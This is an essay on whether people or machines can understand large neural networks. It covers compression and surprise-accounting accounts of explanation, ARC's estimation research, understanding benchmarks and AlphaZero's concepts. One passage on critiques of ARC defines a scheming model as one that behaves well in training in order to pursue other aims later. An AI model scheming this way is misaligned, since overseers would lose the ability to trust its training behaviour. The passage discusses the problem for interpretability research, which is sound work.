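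The theory would still have to fit the observations, but this protects only to the extent that researchers test it thoroughly. One explanation of the rearrangement networks seemed to survive experiments until Wu and colleagues found networks it didn't fit. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti avoid the problem by requiring both intelligibility and sufficient truth for ideal understanding, along with an accurate representation, reasonable endorsement and what they call fit. Account C could be true and accurate, and the checker's verdict would make it reasonable to endorse, but it couldn't give anyone ideal understanding without being intelligible.

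### Whether a changing standard can still be a standard

If intelligibility depends on scientists' training and the period they work in, "understanding" might seem to mean whatever a group of scientists is comfortable with. De Regt gives context a large role. Most philosophers deny that the length of a flagpole's shadow can explain the pole's height, but according to Khalifa, de Regt says that in some contexts it does.

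In *From Explanation to Understanding*, De Regt (2019) argues that his theory can still set norms. It provides a standard for judging whether a particular result gives scientists understanding, though it doesn't give them rules to follow, such as always preferring theories they can picture. What scientists can do with a theory depends on who they are, but for any given group, it is a matter of fact whether they can recognise the theory's consequences. De Regt also uses his account to exclude intelligent design, arguing that nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. Khalifa doubts that this draws a clear line, because the loose principles of psychology and sociology may not do much better.

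De Regt's criteria also leave it unclear how understanding can come in degrees. Lawler raises this objection, and de Regt conceded to Brain Inspired that his book mostly treats understanding as something people either have or lack. For neural networks, a fairly natural way to add degrees is to compare researchers' predictions with results. Researchers could write down what they expect an altered network to do before running it. If they predicted the effects of changing one part very well but did no better than chance on another part, they would understand the model only partly.

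## Definitions of understanding that need no human

A machine could also predict what an altered network will do, and researchers could mark its predictions as they would a person's. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed definitions of understanding that a machine might meet. One defines understanding something as being able to recover a lot of information about it from a short description, and another defines it as succeeding at certain tasks. If either is right, a machine might understand a large model through account C even though no person can read it.

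### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld says he thinks that having a small core of information and being able to work out the rest is understanding itself, rather than just a result of it. He compares himself with students who have just crammed for a logic exam. For a short time they may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised, but he can rebuild the derivation from a few rules and strategies. A fellow student of his once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial line.

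On his definition, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. They must also have some idea of which information is relevant. The context determines what kind of information is useful, so knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't count as understanding logic.

Wilkenfeld measures length with a method from statistics called minimum description length, which adds the length of a general rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves out. Suppose a string of a million digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places. One could store all million digits, or store the rule and use about 20 binary digits to locate each exception. A more elaborate rule that also covered the exceptions might be longer, and would probably do worse on the next million digits.

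This explains why account B gives more understanding than account A. A reader of account B can work out the network's answer to almost any input from a few facts about its mechanism. Someone with only account A would have to memorise 16.8 million results to do the same.

Wilkenfeld's account also leads to a more definite answer than Khalifa's about whether the imaginary person who has memorised all of account C understands the model. The proof is a compressed description of the model, since it is far shorter than a brute-force proof. But the person also needs a mental process for getting useful information out of it. If they can only recite the proof, they understand the model very little.

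Wilkenfeld describes understanding as a state of persons and says that AI researchers are usually trying to imitate it. But the rest of his definition doesn't obviously require a person, and Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) extend it to AI systems in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*. They point out that neural networks often perform much better when their design makes them discard irrelevant information. For example, a network that predicts a protein's shape can ignore the protein's orientation. The improvement is good evidence that compression helps networks perform well, but it doesn't show that a network that compresses well understands anything.

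### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC has a way of measuring explanations without reference to people. It starts from the noise that limits compact proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the work of Gross and colleagues, argues that proofs are too strict for large networks because they must allow for every way the parts might interact. ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which are best guesses that assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and can be revised if someone finds more.

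People already reason like this about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess because no one has found a pattern in them. Interpretability researchers do the same when they explain how one curve-detecting neuron activates another. They assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one that does.

A proof has to assume that small errors add up in the worst possible way, while a heuristic explanation treats most of them as cancelling out. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But an estimate could be badly wrong if the search for structure has missed something important.

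These definitions do not require a human reader. ARC's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding an explanation humans can comprehend will probably be significantly harder than finding any explanation at all. Given a formal definition of an explanation, a computer could search for one much as training searches for good weights.

### Counting surprise

ARC compares heuristic explanations of a network's behaviour by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. The surprise in an explanation is roughly the number of things that had to turn out a particular way for no apparent reason. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten.

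ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It consists of AND gates, which output TRUE if both inputs are TRUE; OR gates, which output TRUE if at least one input is TRUE; and NOT gates, which reverse their input. The two halves of the circuit receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

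| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as easily have been FALSE, so each carries one bit. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. But an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now carries only about 0.415 bits.

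The next pattern is in how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond. In the first layer, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other doesn't, while in later layers the NOT gates match. Checking all 15 pairs of places takes 15 bits. The first gates in the two halves therefore receive exactly opposite signals. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, the opposition weakens by half at each layer, and the two signals that reach the final gate have a correlation of only −0.125. This makes them slightly less likely to be FALSE together, so the chance that the circuit outputs TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%. The 15 bits of explanation reduce the surprise by just over 15 bits.

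The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Checking the seven pairs takes seven more bits. By a rule of logic called De Morgan's law, one half then always outputs the opposite of the other. For any input, one of the two outputs is TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

ARC also has a way to tell when there is probably nothing more to explain. The circuit's builder chose one half at random, copied it with everything reversed, and joined the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 binary choices, which matches the total in the last row. For a trained network, ARC would compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

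The totals are less useful for judging how close someone is to the full explanation. A person who has noticed the NOT gates has found most of the pattern but has lowered their total by less than a tenth of a bit. The measure also sets no limit on how dull a complete explanation can be. If a network has memorised a list of facts, and no explanation has a lower total than the list, ARC counts the list as good enough. So a version of account C that consisted mostly of memorised facts could be a complete explanation.

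### How far ARC has got

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks released in January 2026, uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Researchers fully understand a network if they can estimate its performance from its mechanism with a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of selection in training. One network has ten weights and identifies the smaller of two numbers, making about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation of its accuracy comes to about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 weights.

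It has failed with a network that has 432 parameters. This network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest of the numbers that came before the most recent one. They used the same idea to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't turn these findings into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, so by their own standard they don't fully understand it. De Regt would probably say that they understand part of it, because they could predict the effect of damaging one of those five neurons.

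The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now mostly pursues the easier goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In 2025, ARC proposed a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that every type of network has an estimation method that can do this when given a suitable explanation of the particular network.

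So far the best results are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. They calculate averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the activations in one layer and use them to estimate the same statistics in the next. For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

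The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. A sample of 5,695 random runs will usually miss an event that happens less than once in that many runs. With about the same amount of computation, the method estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer to within 30%.

Extending this to trained networks is much harder, because their weights contain structure that the method must account for. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer writes that the team doesn't yet fully understand how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate in even one non-trivial case. ARC also announced a contest for better estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too is about random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the second phase, which closed in October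 2026, were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

Some critics doubt that the shortest explanation of a model's performance would include what people most need to know. A model might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that scheming may make no difference to performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. ARC would need explanations that reliably include scheming but omit the many other details that make no difference. A researcher who had returned to ARC later replied in a comment that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though the answers were not necessarily more comforting.

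### Whether a zip file understands

A zip program shrinks a file by finding repetition in it, and can later restore the file exactly. If understanding were only compression, it seems that the program would understand the novel or the photographs in the file, but nobody thinks it does.

The same objection applies to networks. Account A covers every input to a small network, and a table of just the network's answers would take about 100 million bits. One could instead write "the answer is the largest number" and list the roughly 13,000 exceptions, which would take about 400,000 bits. This description is about 250 times shorter and perfectly accurate, but it contains nothing about how the network works.

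Requiring a description of the weights as well as the answers doesn't help much. Winer discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning procedure, together with the random numbers used in training, would reproduce AlphaZero exactly. A shorter description would be hard to find, yet someone who had this one might have no idea how AlphaZero chooses a move. Winer suggests that a good explanation might need a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He calls this part of ARC's thinking half-baked, but the example suggests that the time needed to unpack a description matters as well as its length.

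Wilkenfeld accepts that not every kind of compression improves understanding. For example, someone might shorten a proof by noticing that certain symbols repeat, and memorise the rest by brute force. He replies that his account concerns what would enable a person to reconstruct the information, and people can rarely use this kind of compression to do that. He considers it an advantage if this ties understanding to how human minds work.

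Wilkenfeld gives a similar answer to a puzzle in logic. Logicians can build all the usual connectives, such as "and" and "or", from a single one that means "not both". Humphreys argued in 1993 that the resulting system is more unified than the ordinary ones but much less helpful for understanding. Wilkenfeld says that most people can only memorise this system, so for them it isn't really compressed. But a machine might use it as easily as any other. How much a description compresses something therefore depends partly on who or what has to unpack it.

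This reply works for people, but someone who wants a definition of understanding that doesn't involve people can't use it. They need another reason to exclude the zip program. Wilkenfeld's requirement that the information be useful provides part of that reason, because a zip program can restore the table of answers but can't be used to predict what the network would do if someone reversed its attention.

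The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faces a version of the same problem, because an "explanation" could consist of nothing but the network's average output, which the estimating algorithm could copy. ARC therefore requires one explanation to support good estimates for questions chosen at random from a range. It also requires the estimates to be mechanistic, meaning they must follow from the network's structure. If an algorithm with no reason to expect anything but zeros checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time, it may count those hundred results, but it may not assume that the unchecked inputs behave the same way. The same rule forbids copying repetition from a table of answers.

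These two requirements are a reasonable answer to the objection, but an incomplete one because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". They also put less emphasis on length. A short description is valuable because it can be used to answer many questions about the network, including ones nobody had in mind when writing it.

### The explanation and whoever has it

ARC says that surprise accounting measures "the amount of understanding encapsulated by a heuristic explanation". But the last explanation of the circuit totals 23 bits whether or not anyone understands it. Surprise accounting therefore measures how good an explanation is. It could show that account C is an excellent explanation, but not that anybody understands the model.

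Wilkenfeld's definition does describe a state of the one who understands. They must have the short representation themselves and be able to work out further facts from it. Two people could know the same 23-bit explanation, but one might see from it that the circuit would still always output TRUE if someone swapped its two halves, while the other had only memorized the words.

Combining the two views could give a definition that needs no human. An ARC algorithm that stored a good explanation and used it to answer questions about a network would have a compressed representation and a process for unpacking it. It seems to meet Wilkenfeld's conditions, except that it is not a person. The stored explanation alone would not meet them, and neither would the checking program, which only checks whether a proof is valid.

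*Compressing Graphs* proposes a more specific account of the representation, which combines compression with Grimm's emphasis on structure. On this account, a person who understands something has in mind a graph, or network of connected points, that they can compress. A rule with a list of exceptions would then have the wrong form, however short it was. A machine's representation might well be such a graph.

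### Giving people and machines the same test

Another approach is to define understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks, regardless of what happens inside the person or machine performing them. Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt (2024) propose this in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They would ask humans and AI systems the same kinds of questions and compare the results.

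Their questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest are requests for information, such as what a small network outputs when it receives 12, 40, 41 and 7. Harder ones are "why" questions, which require the candidate to arrange what it knows into an explanation. The hardest are about what would happen if things were different, for example if someone reversed the network's attention. The test builds on de Regt's earlier test of recognising a theory's consequences, and its levels allow for degrees of understanding.

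A candidate might pass by memorising the answers. The benchmark can guard against this with new questions, since there are endless ways to alter a network. Preventing a machine from answering by brute calculation is harder. De Regt's test excludes exact calculation, which is a sensible rule for people because they would need years to work through a network by hand. But a computer can run an altered small network in a fraction of a second and read off the answer without knowing why it is correct.

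ARC's comparison with sampling suggests a fairer rule for machines, under which a machine would have to answer more accurately than it could by using the same computation to run the network. Like de Regt's original test, this rule rewards predicting what a system will do without simulating it, but it makes no assumption about how fast the candidate can calculate.

Some answers about account C would also be difficult to mark. Researchers can mark an answer to a "what if" question by altering the model and running it. But if a machine's answer to a "why" question depends on an alien concept, no human examiner can judge whether it is a good explanation. A program could check that each statement is true, but a list of true statements might not explain anything. The benchmark would therefore test prediction much better than explanation when accounts are unreadable.

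*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways in which a machine can contribute to scientific understanding. It can act as a microscope, revealing things that experiments can't, or as a source of inspiration. In both cases, humans do the understanding. A machine could also be an "agent of understanding" that itself generalises from observations and applies scientific concepts to new phenomena. Krenn and his colleagues collected dozens of stories from scientists who work with computers and found no example of such an agent. Their survey is four years old, so it is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

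One proposed test of whether an agent understands a theory involves a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a human or a machine, explains the theory and its typical consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't find a difference in the quality of their explanations across a variety of contexts, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

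This test is demanding, and passing it would be impressive evidence of understanding. But it requires a human who can learn what the machine knows. A machine that understood a model through a concept too alien for any human to learn would fail, however well it used the concept. Yet a physicist can understand quantum mechanics without being able to teach it to a four-year-old. The test therefore seems better as one way to show that a machine understands than as a definition of machine understanding.

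### Humphreys on human-centred epistemology

Philosophers have traditionally asked what humans can know with their own senses and reasoning. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys argues that this is no longer adequate for science, because science has made much of its progress by going beyond people's natural abilities. Telescopes and particle detectors respond to things no eye could see, and nobody now thinks astronomy should be limited to what is visible without instruments. Computers similarly extend reasoning by carrying out calculations no mathematician could finish. It would be arbitrary to accept help with seeing but insist that a human be able to follow every step of reasoning.

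*The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) argues that computers are now better epistemic authorities than people in some areas of science. This creates what the paper calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their abilities. The paper distinguishes a hybrid situation, in which humans and machines do science together, from an automated one, in which machines do it alone. Scientists in the hybrid situation still have to choose methods and present results in ways that suit human minds, whereas automated science could be done without regard to human limits.

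Humphreys makes a strong case that a result can belong to science even if no human could have derived it or checked it by hand. If he is right, people's inability to follow account C is no reason to deny that it is a correct explanation or that science could use it.

A telescope extends what an astronomer can see because the astronomer looks through it. If a machine reasons its way to account C and no one can follow the result, it is less obvious that the machine has extended anyone's reasoning. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that human limits shouldn't determine what can be understood. A nonhuman being that could follow account C would still understand the model.

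Understanding can also be defined as something only humans have. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes it partly as the ability of humans to explain claims, assumptions, methods and limitations, and to challenge those claims and reject them when necessary. This definition is sensible in a work about what human scientists should preserve, but it can't show that machines lack understanding, because it excludes them from the start. If a machine could do all the same things, it would be odd to deny that it understood solely because it wasn't human.

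### Whether a machine that passes would understand

Suppose an AI system stores a compressed explanation of a large model. It can answer new questions about what the model does and why, and predict the effects of changes, using much less computation than running the model would take. It could then anticipate changes, as Grimm requires, and control the inferences, as Hills requires. If it could also pick out new texts with the properties in its explanation, it would meet Strevens's main condition.

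The philosopher John Searle would have rejected any definition of understanding that a program could meet just by giving good answers. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. The answers are excellent, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

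Critics have replied that the whole system might understand even if the person inside doesn't. Searle's argument may also have less force here than it does for understanding Chinese, because it relies on a gap between the symbols in the room and the things outside that they refer to, such as restaurants or hamburgers. A neural network is itself a set of numbers and operations, and another program can inspect all of it, alter it and observe what follows. When such a program uses a symbol for a weight, its connection with that weight is about as direct as possible.

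This doesn't settle whether the system has a mind, and someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will still deny that the system understands. But de Regt's point that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding makes that requirement hard to defend. If a person answered all the same questions, we would say they understood the model, and few of us would first ask what it felt like. It seems reasonable to say the same of the system, at least for understanding-why.

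The estimating algorithm that ARC hopes to build might understand the model to some degree, but much less than a system that could complete all three levels of the benchmark. It would estimate how often things happen, including in some unusual circumstances, but it wouldn't answer "why" questions or choose which changes were worth asking about. In Wilkenfeld's terms, it would generate a narrow range of information and have little ability to identify what was relevant.

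### What its users would understand

Wilkenfeld says that scientists who rely on computers can understand a good deal. They may know what kind of answer to expect and know the theory well enough to use the computer properly, and they can remember the results. The astronomer Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of exploding star largely because he remembers the results of calculations that he could never repeat unaided. If a scientist's computer freezes, we don't usually say that she has stopped understanding her subject.

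But on Wilkenfeld's view, someone who only knew which button to press or whom to ask would understand very little, because the short representation and the ability to unpack it would belong to the machine or person they relied on.

An engineer with access to a machine that understood a large model might or might not come to understand the model herself. If she asked the machine thousands of questions, noticed patterns in the answers and began to predict them, she would understand part of the model, even if the machine's explanation remained unreadable. If she only passed its answers on, she would understand the model no better than before. Being told why something happens is sometimes enough to understand it, but only if the listener can grasp the reason.

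Some philosophers argue that a notebook or phone can become part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. Wilkenfeld leaves open how this idea would fit with his account. If it applied here, the engineer and the machine might form a single system that understood the model. She might still do no more than type the questions, and she could not answer any of them if the machine froze.

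## Whether networks use concepts that humans cannot learn

If a machine's answers about a large model rely on concepts that humans cannot learn, an engineer won't understand them however many questions she asks. Nobody knows whether neural networks have such concepts. Some researchers conjecture that they have few or none, while others argue that they could have many. A handful of teams have tried to teach people what networks have learned or to translate it for them.

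### Unfamiliar concepts and alien ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start by distinguishing machine concepts, which a network can work with, from human concepts, which the person interpreting the network can already understand. The two sets overlap. For example, researchers who studied the clock-arithmetic network already knew what a rotation was and only had to discover that the network used rotations.

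People could come to understand some of the machine concepts outside the overlap with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The sets of points in the rearrangement networks were outside the overlap until Wu and colleagues described them. The remaining machine concepts are alien, meaning that the network's computation depends on them but no explanation would make them understandable to a human.

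People don't have to share a network's concepts already to understand it. Some researchers think that all sufficiently large neural systems end up with the same concepts, perhaps because they learn about the same world. If this is true of human brains too, the gap between human and machine concepts should shrink as networks grow. Even if it is false, people might be able to learn a network's concepts from the right explanation, which would be enough to rule out concepts that humans cannot learn.

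### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand most of what is important to an intelligence's behaviour (the weak version) or all of it (the strong version). Both versions apply only to intelligences with "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define that class. They allow the humans help, including as much time as they need, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

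The principle owes a lot to the physicist David Deutsch's idea that people are universal explainers. The model for this idea is the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. A newer computer may be faster, but it can't compute anything that an older one can't. If people are universal in a similar way, a machine could find explanations sooner than people and hold more of them in memory, but it couldn't have one that people couldn't understand.

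Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version, since researchers could hardly explain a model to people who couldn't understand most of its concepts. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

The comparison with computers doesn't supply one either. With enough paper and time, a person could do every multiplication in a neural network by hand, so people are already universal in the sense that applies to computers. But doing this would give them only something like account A. Explanatory Optimism requires a further argument that anyone who can carry out a computation can also come to understand why it works.

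Another problem is that the complexity class is undefined. If it contains only intelligences that humans can understand, the principle is true by definition and doesn't help with any particular network. The principle becomes a bold claim that needs evidence if the class contains every network anyone might train.

Even the strong version might not make account C readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the length of a good explanation to grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network, and not to grow with the number of possible inputs. This excludes account A but still allows very long explanations. If the length grew as the three-quarters power of the number of weights, the explanation of a model with a trillion weights would have about a billion steps, too many to be readable even if every concept were familiar.

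### Finding a distinction without knowing what it means

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions xeno-representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope to exclude this possibility.

Researchers can identify a representation without interpreting it. Suppose they notice a pattern that recurs in a model's activations. They can check whether it also appears in new contexts, and measure how the model's behaviour changes when they strengthen or remove it. To test whether the effect is specific to this pattern, they can disturb the model equally strongly in random directions and compare the results. They can also find out which other patterns it resembles. They would then know where the representation is and what it does, but they might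 still not know what it means.

In one example, Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person would probably say that all of these overturn an expectation. The feature might represent something more exact that "overturned expectation" only roughly describes.

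Pierucci and colleagues give a stranger example when they ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents both as lists of numbers, there is a list halfway between them, but they note that this is of interest only if the model does something with it. All their examples are hypothetical.

People who think networks use concepts that humans cannot learn have an explanation for why nobody has found one. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar things in language models, such as refusal, sentiment and geographical location, but many of their methods can find only what someone has already thought of. A probe, for instance, is a small program that learns to detect a property from a model's activations, and researchers must train it on examples labelled with that property. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge its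 results by whether a person can label them afterwards. They could therefore miss concepts that humans cannot learn, even if networks use many of them.

This is a good reason not to count the many familiar concepts found in networks as evidence against alien ones. It doesn't show that alien concepts exist, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on human writing should share many concepts with people. They add that agreement among networks wouldn't rule out alien concepts, since separately trained networks could all learn a distinction that people lack.

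Pierucci and colleagues do not clearly distinguish concepts people lack from concepts people cannot learn. They introduce xeno-representations as more than ideas that people could understand once they heard them, but their formal definition requires only that no adequate human concept is available. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue", but an English speaker can quickly learn the difference. One of Pierucci and colleagues' own examples, a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, is by their account something people could describe completely. A xeno-representation may therefore be no more than an unfamiliar concept.

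People understand ultraviolet light although they can't see it, so a network's concepts aren't necessarily impossible for humans to learn just because its data come from senses that humans lack. For example, an electronic nose records a smell as the changing responses of a set of gas sensors. A network trained on these records could draw distinctions that no human nose can, but being unable to smell a difference doesn't prevent anyone from learning what it is.

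### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They treat a property of a network's internal state as a set of possible states. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight possible states, and the property "the first neuron is on" corresponds to four of them. Any selection of the eight states counts as a property, so there are 2⁸, or 256, properties.

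In an idealised network, activations can take any value on a continuous scale, so the network has infinitely many states. All finite descriptions can be listed in an endless numbered list, starting with the shortest. Each set of states corresponds to a property of the network, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that there are too many such sets for any numbered list. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

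Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and one can describe any property by listing the states that have it. The difficulty is the length of the description. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one property in 16 million has a description that short, and nearly all the others have no description much shorter than a complete list.

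The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost everything. The molecules in a box of gas also have far more possible arrangements, and sets of arrangements, than anyone could describe. Physicists still understand gases because nearly all of those sets make no difference to how a gas behaves.

The argument's numbers are also so large because they count properties that no actual network could use. If a network uses a distinction, some later part of the network has to respond to it, and the weights of that part are a finite description of the response. A network therefore can't use a property that has no finite description, or one whose shortest description is much longer than the network.

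This doesn't show that people could understand the properties that remain, since a description of one might consist of a billion weights. But people can learn some concepts without being able to describe them. As Strevens points out, dog owners can recognise dogs without being able to define them. Pierucci and colleagues say that the argument concerns possible properties, and that it is an empirical question whether trained models use any that lie outside human concepts.

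### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct evidence comes from AlphaZero, which never studied human games but plays chess far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a pattern of activation that was stronger at every step of the chosen continuation. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

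Most candidate concepts were of little use because they were already well known or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that remained, the earlier version learned much more from these examples than from random positions. In 50 rounds of training, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play.

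Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that might be new to people. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its pattern more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones after both filters. The test is indirect because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, not what the players were thinking.

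Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
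| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The scores are therefore decent evidence that the players learned something, but a poor measure of how much they learned.

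The grandmasters' comments are more persuasive. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn into advancing. This left the enemy king more exposed, so that in one continuation White could sacrifice the queen. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster could explain what was wrong with the natural move and why it helped to provoke the pawn. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

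Another concept involved gaining space even if it meant giving up material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and that players may need more examples to learn it. A few missed puzzles after such a short lesson are little evidence that humans cannot learn the concept.

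These concepts may not have been very foreign. Chess players already know about space, exposed kings and weak pawns. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which of these it gives weight to in a given position, because it never learned human rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. The grandmasters may have learned when to break familiar rules, which is easier than learning a concept with no familiar parts.

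The filters removed concepts too idiosyncratic to teach by example, so the grandmasters saw a favourable sample of AlphaZero's concepts. Because the pupil was a network, the filters didn't guarantee that people could learn the concepts that remained. The experiment shows that some of a superhuman program's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, at least by some of the best players in the world, but not whether all such concepts are.

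### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for new vocabulary by teaching through examples. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (one of Schut's colleagues on the chess experiment) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words to communicate. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but precise enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

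People already understand length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word for a concept people have. Teaching people a word for a concept that only the model uses is harder, because they can't tell from a name such as "property F" which texts have the property.

### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to translate a model's activations into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model to do this. The first copy receives an activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes a short text. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them.

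A score of 0 means that the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the pair on summaries of the passages the activations came from, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts do seem to describe something real. In one experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the text for its activation at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in this text to fit "mouse", had the second copy turn both versions back into numbers, and added the difference between the two sets of numbers to the model's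 activation. About half the time, the model ended its line in keeping with the edit, usually with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

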